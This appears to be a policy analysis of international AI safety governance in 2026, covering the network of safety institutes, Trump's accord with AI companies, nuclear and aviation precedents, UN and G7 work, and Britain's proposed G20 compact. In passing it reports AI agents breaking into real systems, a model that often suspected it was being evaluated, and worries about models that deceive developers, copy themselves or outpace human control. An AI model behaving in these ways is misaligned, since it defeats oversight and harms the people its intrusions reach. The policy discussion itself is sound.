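Officials under President Biden denied that safety and growth were in conflict. At the network's launch, Commerce Secretary Raimondo said that "safety is good for innovation" because people trust safe products and adopt them sooner. The administration still asked companies for voluntary commitments rather than imposing rules on them. The White House (2024) called these commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation" in July 2024, when Apple joined the 15 companies that had already made them.

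Trump has been more openly worried that oversight could hold back AI. In May 2026 he postponed signing an order on the review of new models because he was concerned that it could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday reported. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order*, notes that Trump signed another version less than two weeks later. That version, Executive Order 14409, makes participation voluntary for developers. At the UN that September, Trump refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution".

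People who run or invest in AI companies also made some of the biggest personal donations that MAGA Inc., a political committee supporting Trump, received in 2025, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman together gave $25 million. Such donations probably help executives get a hearing, though they do not prove that the president changed any policy in return.

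Yet some of these executives were asking for more restraint. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang thought the fears were overblown, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of respondents also said that slowing AI development would be good.

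Fear for domestic industry would lead governments to favor weak national rules as well as weak international ones, so it cannot by itself explain why they preferred a national body to an international one. If anything, a government worried about its companies falling behind should prefer rules that also bind their foreign competitors.

### Reluctance to be bound

On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Earlier that day the Secretary-General, Antonio Guterres, had said that the countries leading in AI must share information on new safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). His request was modest and close to the incident reporting proposed in Venice. Trump did not offer to share anything and said the United States would watch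 AI through its own Department of Justice.

Other governments were more willing. Before the assembly, the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. As Roytburg points out, the United States and China did not support them. These two countries would give up the most under such an agreement because they have the leading developers, while the others would mostly be restricting foreign companies.

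This reluctance began before the Trump administration. Biden's officials helped write the network's founding texts, under which members share information only "as appropriate" and "retain flexibility" over how they assess risks. Those officials kept open the option of doing more later, whereas Trump has ruled out international control on principle.

This explanation, combined with American control over access, fits the evidence best. It accounts for what the members agreed to, since common testing methods leave each government free to decide what to do with the results. It also accounts for their failure to agree on even those emergency measures that would take little money or effort, because a duty to report incidents would still bind them. Its main weakness is that it does not fit the EU, which has bound its own members with a law and would probably accept further obligations. But an emergency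 body without the United States would be of limited use.

### The American turn to standards and competition

At the network's launch in San Francisco, Raimondo said, "We can't release models that are going to endanger people." Two months later Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety".

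When the American institute became CAISI in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST. NIST openly treats the network as a place to advance American interests. It now presents the network as CAISI's creation, although the network began seven months before the institute took that name.

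The change was only partly a retreat from oversight. In 2026 the US government signed testing agreements with more companies, forced Anthropic to withdraw a model and tried to decide which foreigners could test new models. Trump's officials have arguably interfered more with individual models than Biden's did, but they have done so in the name of national security and do not want other countries involved.

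The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, belongs to the same policy. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and federal agencies received an order to use it the same day.) The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up:

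- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

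The Venice signatories would have welcomed the accord's outside auditors, but these auditors report to each company's board, not to a national authority, and nobody outside the company can stop a release. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Trump's adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei also signed, but called the accord only "a start".

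Its signatories left open turning the measures into law later, and the administration has made small moves in that direction. Trump said after the signing that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. On 9 October the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. If the government enforces this requirement, it will fill one of the largest gaps in the American system, but other countries will benefit only if Washington shares the reports with them.

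### What governments gave the nuclear and aviation bodies

People who want an international body for AI often point to the IAEA. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like it for superintelligence. Others prefer the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets common rules for air travel. The table also includes a treaty on nuclear accidents because it is the closest precedent for the emergency arrangements proposed in Venice.

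| | ICAO | IAEA | Early notification of nuclear accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted by | Wartime growth in flying and the expected return of civil air travel | The spread of nuclear technology after the Second World War | The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 |
| Time needed | 28 months from signature (December 1944) to taking effect | About 44 months from Eisenhower's proposal to taking effect | Six months from the explosion to taking effect |
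| What states gave it | The task of adopting common standards, which states must follow or report that they do not | The task of promoting civil nuclear energy and inspecting it for diversion to weapons | A duty to warn countries that an accident may affect |
| What states kept | Licensing, accident investigation and the power to ground aircraft | Nuclear weapons, and decisions about the safety of their own reactors | Silence about accidents with nuclear weapons, if they choose |

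None of these arrangements replaced national authorities. ICAO cannot ground an unsafe airline, and the IAEA cannot close a dangerous reactor. The aviation rules have force partly because countries with large markets help enforce them. Since 1992 the United States has checked whether other countries' aviation authorities meet ICAO standards, and it restricts flights by airlines from countries that fail. The Venice signatories similarly suggested using access to markets as an incentive.

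The IAEA also came from a second attempt at international nuclear control. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Eisenhower's later plan for the agency required much less of governments. Supporters of an AI body could conclude that they should start with the least demanding of the Venice proposals.

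The comparison with nuclear energy is weakest for inspection. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium, seal containers and compare the amounts with a country's records. A trained AI model is a file that somebody can copy in secret without removing the original. The IAEA also helped countries build civil nuclear programmes in return. An AI body would need to offer a similar incentive, perhaps early access to models, but the companies and the American government control that access.

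Aviation also differs from AI because airlines could not fly between countries until governments agreed on common rules, whereas companies can sell AI services across borders without them. Plane crashes are visible, and a century of investigations has taught engineers how to prevent them. Outsiders have learned of most AI incidents so far only when a developer chose to disclose them.

The treaty on nuclear accidents is the most useful model. Soviet officials did not publicly acknowledge the Chernobyl explosion for more than two days, and did so only after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention that requires states to notify others at once of accidents that have released radiation across a border or are likely to. The American and European rules on AI incidents mostly require reports only after harm has occurred.

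A similar rule for AI would have required the American government to tell Australia about the Medicare breach as soon as it knew, but OpenAI would first have had to tell the American government. Sweden had its own evidence of an accident because it could detect the radiation, while Australia had none until OpenAI wrote to it. States would therefore need to require companies to report incidents to them before they could usefully promise to warn each other.

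There has also been no AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl. The intrusions of 2026 embarrassed several governments, but the known damage was small. ICAO shows that governments do not always need a catastrophe to cooperate, though in that case they all expected to profit quickly.

### Was the choice right?

Defenders of the national model can reasonably argue that the institutes gave governments people who could test models while treaty negotiators would still have been arguing about definitions. Negotiators in 2023 would probably have written rules for that year's chatbots that might not have covered the agents that broke into computer systems three years later. An institute can change its tests in weeks, whereas amending a treaty often takes years.

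A loose network may also have been the only arrangement that could survive a change of government in Washington. Trump has withdrawn the United States from the Paris climate agreement twice, as Kovac notes, and an international body with power over American AI companies would have been an obvious next target. The United States stayed in the network and helped write its guidance. British and French officials can still discuss testing with their American colleagues because membership did not require the United States to give up anything important.

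This argument is a persuasive defence of the institutes and of not starting with a powerful regulator, but it does not justify having no emergency plan. A duty to warn other countries would not have tied governments to the science of 2023, since they could have left the technical details to the institutes and revised them as they learned more. Trump might have rejected even that duty, but Biden's officials could have put it on the agenda and did not.

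### National institutes as a first stage

The network could still grow into something closer to the Venice proposal. ICAO and the IAEA both gained powers gradually. ICAO began regular compulsory audits of its members' safety oversight only in 1999, more than fifty years after its founding. The IAEA's inspections became compulsory for most countries only under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. States gave the agency wider inspection rights in 1997, after it emerged that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors.

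Common testing methods are a plausible start, because members who trust each other's results could later agree on warning thresholds. National reporting duties would also help, since a government can share only the incidents it hears about. The EU already has such duties, and the American task force has announced one. According to Butcher, in October 2026 Narayan was preparing amendments to a British cybersecurity bill to tighten the rules for reporting AI-related breaches at critical infrastructure companies. If three of the network's members collected such reports, they could agree to exchange the urgent ones without creating a new organisation.

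But national institutes can also come to share less with each other. The more closely they work with intelligence and defence agencies, the more of their findings become secret. Britain and the United States have both moved their institutes closer to these agencies, and the dispute over access showed that even close allies may try to keep new models to themselves for a time. The nuclear and aviation bodies needed the support of the leading powers. The Soviet Union stayed out of ICAO until 1970, but the United States, then the dominant country in civil aviation, had called the founding conference. No country of comparable influence is trying to turn the AI network into an emergency body. Britain is the most likely to try. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which unlike the network includes China, to seek common safety standards.

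## Is the international body now being built in another forum?

No forum is yet building the body that the Venice signatories asked for. In the summer of 2026 the United Nations, the G7 and a new Chinese-led organisation all worked on AI governance, but none of them has powers over developers or a known plan for an AI emergency. The Manchester Compact, which the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed on 30 November, comes closer. It would be an agreement among the G20 countries, and it includes incident reporting and outside checks on developers. Other governments have not yet accepted it, and Burnham has not said what institution would run it.

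The table compares these efforts with the four main functions of the Venice body. It also includes the body that about 400 scientists proposed in October.

| | Brings safety authorities together | Minimum measures | Incident reports and contingency plans | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | All governments meet, but not as safety authorities | None | None | None |
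| G7 | Leaders and ministers meet | Voluntary reporting by companies | Leaders discussed sharing incidents | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries, none of them Western | None known | None known | None known |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Through the G20, if members agree | Four general principles and technical standards | Quick reporting by developers, no contingency plans | Outside checks on developers, not on states |
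| October letter (proposed) | Not the main aim | Containment standards for models that can carry out cyberattacks | A registry of significant incidents | Independent oversight of the same models |

### Two bodies at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has created a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year remit to assess the evidence about AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. Its first session, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, was the first AI forum to give all 193 member states a seat, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

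Yoshua Bengio, a founder of the scientists' dialogues, chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI together with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's central warning in its *Preliminary Report* is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also describes a dilemma in which governments need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. The Venice signatories gave a similar reason for making emergency agreements in advance.

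But Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend any policies, arguing that recommendations would politicise the panel's work on evidence. This is a fair worry for a body that needs the trust of both Washington and Beijing. The panel can therefore tell governments that safeguards are falling behind, but it leaves them to decide what to do. Before its next annual report, it plans a short study of how well existing governance instruments work, which might bring it closer to the Venice questions.

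The Global Dialogue has the membership that the network lacks, since China and the United States both take part. It has no power to bind them, and the General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Governments may also want it to focus on something other than safety. In the consultations before the Geneva session, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group whose first priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries develop and use AI themselves. Most other groups put safety first. The American speaker, a White House adviser, talked mainly about AI adoption and economic growth.

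Tanner and colleagues also summarise a discussion among officials and experts later that month. One unnamed speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing bodies, like an orchestra's conductor. Such coordination would be useful if one of those bodies handled AI emergencies.

### Incident sharing at the G7

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies whose summits the EU also attends. It has no founding treaty and cannot enforce what its leaders agree. The leaders met at Évian in France on 15–17 June, and incident sharing was one of the main AI topics. France also invited partner countries, including Kenya and South Korea, so eight of the network's ten members took part in some way, all except Australia and Singapore.

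The group would have been well suited to agreeing on a list of emergency contacts, but Tanner and colleagues describe no such agreement. The AI commitments they report are mostly about children. One, for example, is to adapt a chatbot's language to the user's age.

Some groundwork for an international body exists. In May the G7 updated the reporting framework of its Hiroshima AI Process, under which developers voluntarily describe how they manage risks. Supporters also want more countries to adopt the OECD's existing categories for AI incidents. Governments can't easily compare incident reports if each counts different events, so New York and California have already coordinated their definitions. But the leaders at Évian did not mention the Hiroshima process in their texts.

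PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that on the last day of the summit, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States to set rules and standards for AI. Such a coalition could have real force over those companies. But it would probably look more like the network than the Venice body, because an American-led group would be unlikely to include China. It would also need an American president who wanted to lead it.

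### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization is meant to be a permanent organisation with a founding agreement, and in that formal respect it comes closest to the Venice proposal. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Its headquarters will probably be there too.

Its purpose is very different. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and at the Shanghai meeting they promised to help other countries build their own capabilities and narrow the "intelligence gap". Governments had told the UN that they wanted this kind of help most. The speakers whom Tanner and colleagues summarise were dismissive of the launch, which they saw as more about appearances than clear commitments. They pointed to the lack of Western signatories and the small number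 of African ones. The forum where they spoke is run by American and European think tanks, and Chinese officials would no doubt describe the launch differently. Still, there is no public sign that members would have to report incidents or let anyone check their developers.

China could add these functions later. It already lists AI incidents in its national emergency plan, which most of the network's members do not appear to have done, and it could offer its methods to the organisation. At the UN's AI for Good summit in July, the Chinese state research academy CAICT also launched an initiative to pool methods and resources for testing models worldwide. This overlaps with the network's main work. If each group develops its own tests, testers in China and Britain may learn little from each other's safety results.

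### What Britain proposes

The G20 is a more promising place for an emergency agreement than the G7 or the network because it includes the United States, China, the EU, the African Union and most other large economies. Britain presides over it in 2027. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Burnham told the Labour Party conference in the autumn that he wanted a "new global code" for AI. By 30 November the code had a name and some content.

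In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails" on which Burnham wants urgent international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
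- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham announced them in a parliamentary committee, citing a letter from AISI's directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors with little or no human involvement. They wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They stressed that they were highly uncertain, but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

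Their evidence includes a report from Anthropic that AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. According to the letter, there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, so no developer could show today that it fully meets the first guardrail. The third guardrail is also difficult to meet. When AISI evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected in 85% of runs that it was being examined.

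The second and third guardrails closely match what the scientists asked for in Venice, and the first is the general aim behind their red lines. But the Prime Minister's Office mentions no register of models, tripwires or contingency plans. It proposes checks on developers, but none on whether states keep their commitments. It also doesn't say which governments should be told about an incident or whom to contact in them, details that mattered in the Medicare case.

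Burnham may fill some of these gaps during the presidency. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) notes that the compact "is not an agreed pact", and Burnham has told MPs that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. As a next step, AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, so that governments can discuss them.

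### Britain's own laws

The British government is asking other countries for measures that it has not written into its own law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's rules for AI safety. Britain has no mandatory incident reporting, no independent verification of developers' safety claims and no power to demand access to a model or stop its release.

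The government plans to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This would help when a hospital knows it is under attack, but it would do little in a case like the Medicare breach, which the victim had not noticed.

Ministers want an international agreement before they introduce a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a reasonable case for this order. The committee itself notes that companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British law might also lead some of them to withdraw their models from Britain.

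But it is harder to ask China for incident reports and independent checks that Britain doesn't require. Ministers also seem unsure how much law they want. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told an audience in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the position. Training on unlicensed material exposes a developer to lawsuits, but the law does not forbid training as such.

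The committee has meanwhile asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which Britain would try to secure in 2027. Conventions normally bind the states that ratify them. If the MPs persuade the government to seek one, the British plan would move much closer to the Venice Proposals.

### What the network would do

Although Britain coordinates the network, the Prime Minister's Office does not mention it, and it has no announced role in the compact. Burnham has instead given the work to AISI, which will write the proposed standards and make its expertise available to other countries.

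The network's guidance could still be the starting point for those standards. Eight of its ten members are also G20 members, and Kenya is represented through the African Union, so only Singapore has no representation there. But the guidance covers automated tests of what models can do, while the first guardrail is about how they behave and whether people can stop them. The network's members would have to finish their planned work on agents and start work on tests of how models tend to behave before they could contribute much on human control.

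There is also a political problem, because China, India and Brazil had no part in writing the guidance. If Britain brought it to the G20 as a finished product, it would be asking them to adopt the rules of a group they don't belong to. Britain would probably do better to offer the methods as a draft and let Chinese laboratories repeat the joint exercises on the same public models, neither of which would require sharing secrets.

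The members' technical staff could also serve as emergency contacts. Chatham House recommends networks of experts for AI crises, modelled on those cybersecurity agencies already use. The institutes' staff have worked together since 2024, but they would need somebody on duty at night and their governments' permission to pass on warnings.

Any standards that emerge will probably be voluntary at first. On 12 October the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wanted to work with companies on best practice that might later inform formal standards.

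### The scientists' letter of October 2026

A day after AISI published that view, around 400 scientists from 34 countries argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both took part in the Venice dialogue, were among them. The scientists proposed a new international body for AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

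The summer's incidents shaped the letter's request. Developers would at first isolate such models from outside networks and accept independent oversight. The body would set common containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which the scientists want it to publish eventually. They asked everyone who develops or tests these models to adopt strict standards immediately, without waiting for governments to build a formal regime.

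This is much narrower than the Venice proposals. The Venice signatories also wanted protection against models that deceive their developers, copy themselves or help people build weapons, and some of these dangers have little to do with hacking. A model on a perfectly isolated server could still give good advice on making a biological virus, as long as somebody could read its answers. The signatories also asked for registration, tripwires, contingency plans, safety cases and ways for states to check each other. None of these appears in the Reuters account of the letter.

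The narrower request has some advantages. In 2024 loss of control was still largely a prediction, but by October 2026 several companies had admitted that their models had broken into real systems. Governments can fairly easily check whether a test machine has an internet connection, while no one can easily check whether a model is honest. A registry could be useful even if only some countries joined.

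The scientists ask only that models start out isolated, so they seem to accept that many agents will need the internet later. But they don't specify what a developer must show before connecting an agent, which is the hardest thing to decide.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. Virkkunen's view that the EU's AI Act is sufficient also gives the EU less reason to push for a new body, although the act does nothing for a victim in Australia or Kenya.

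### Washington and Beijing

The United States would press G20 members not to establish new institutions for overseeing AI, a White House official said as the country prepared to host a G20 technology meeting in North Carolina on 1 September (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, citing Reuters). Canada signalled that it would argue for more attention to safety and public trust. Three weeks later, Trump told the UN to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

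The Americans also chair the Miami summit, where AISI's standards will come up for discussion. The compact may be worded with this in mind. Burnham has asked for principles and standards, which the American request does not rule out. Trump's accord with six AI companies already includes outside auditors and controls on what models do, so he could conceivably sign a text that told companies to do what they had already promised him. Getting him to accept a duty to warn other governments would be harder, and an international inspectorate looks unachievable while he is president.

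Britain has little leverage of its own, as the dispute over AISI's access to new models showed. Stan (2026) reports in *'Rise to this moment'* that Burnham promoted common rules and announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in the same UN speech.

China's position is less clear. It supports international institutions for AI, but it is building one of its own and may not want to help a British initiative succeed. Experts at the July discussion disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously before they saw evidence of human-level AI. Some thought recent American models had already begun to change the policymakers' minds. Chinese rules use some of the same risk categories as the international safety report that Bengio chairs, so negotiators would at least have some terms in common.

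The United States also has a rival group, Pax Silica, a partnership on the supply chains for chips and AI. It had 24 signatories by the end of June, and at its summit that month the United States and 34 other countries endorsed a pro-growth approach to AI. Tanner and colleagues report that, after the Fable 5 episode, many of the signatories want assurances that they will keep access to American models. Countries in that position may hesitate to back a plan that Trump dislikes.

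Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, according to a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). At the 2009 London summit, the leaders agreed to set up the Financial Stability Board. The board cannot force states to do anything, but they use it to coordinate rules and watch for risks. An AI board with similar powers could carry out the first Venice function and perhaps the third. But Burnham is trying to get an agreement before a crisis, whereas Brown was working in the middle of one that had hit the American economy first, with an American president who wanted help.

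Krasodomski (2026) argues in the Chatham House article *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs both the United States and China to join. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, so an agreement without them would directly cover only about a tenth of that power.

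A smaller coalition could still influence companies that want to sell to its members. The EU can already restrict a model's access to its market, and if Britain, Canada, Japan and others made prompt incident reports a condition of sale, American developers would have a commercial reason to send them. Chinese developers who publish their models for anyone to download would be harder to influence. The United States and China may find it easier to agree on particular problems, and the experts in July suggested two: how to respond to incidents involving openly available models, and how to report AI risks that could spread through the financial system.
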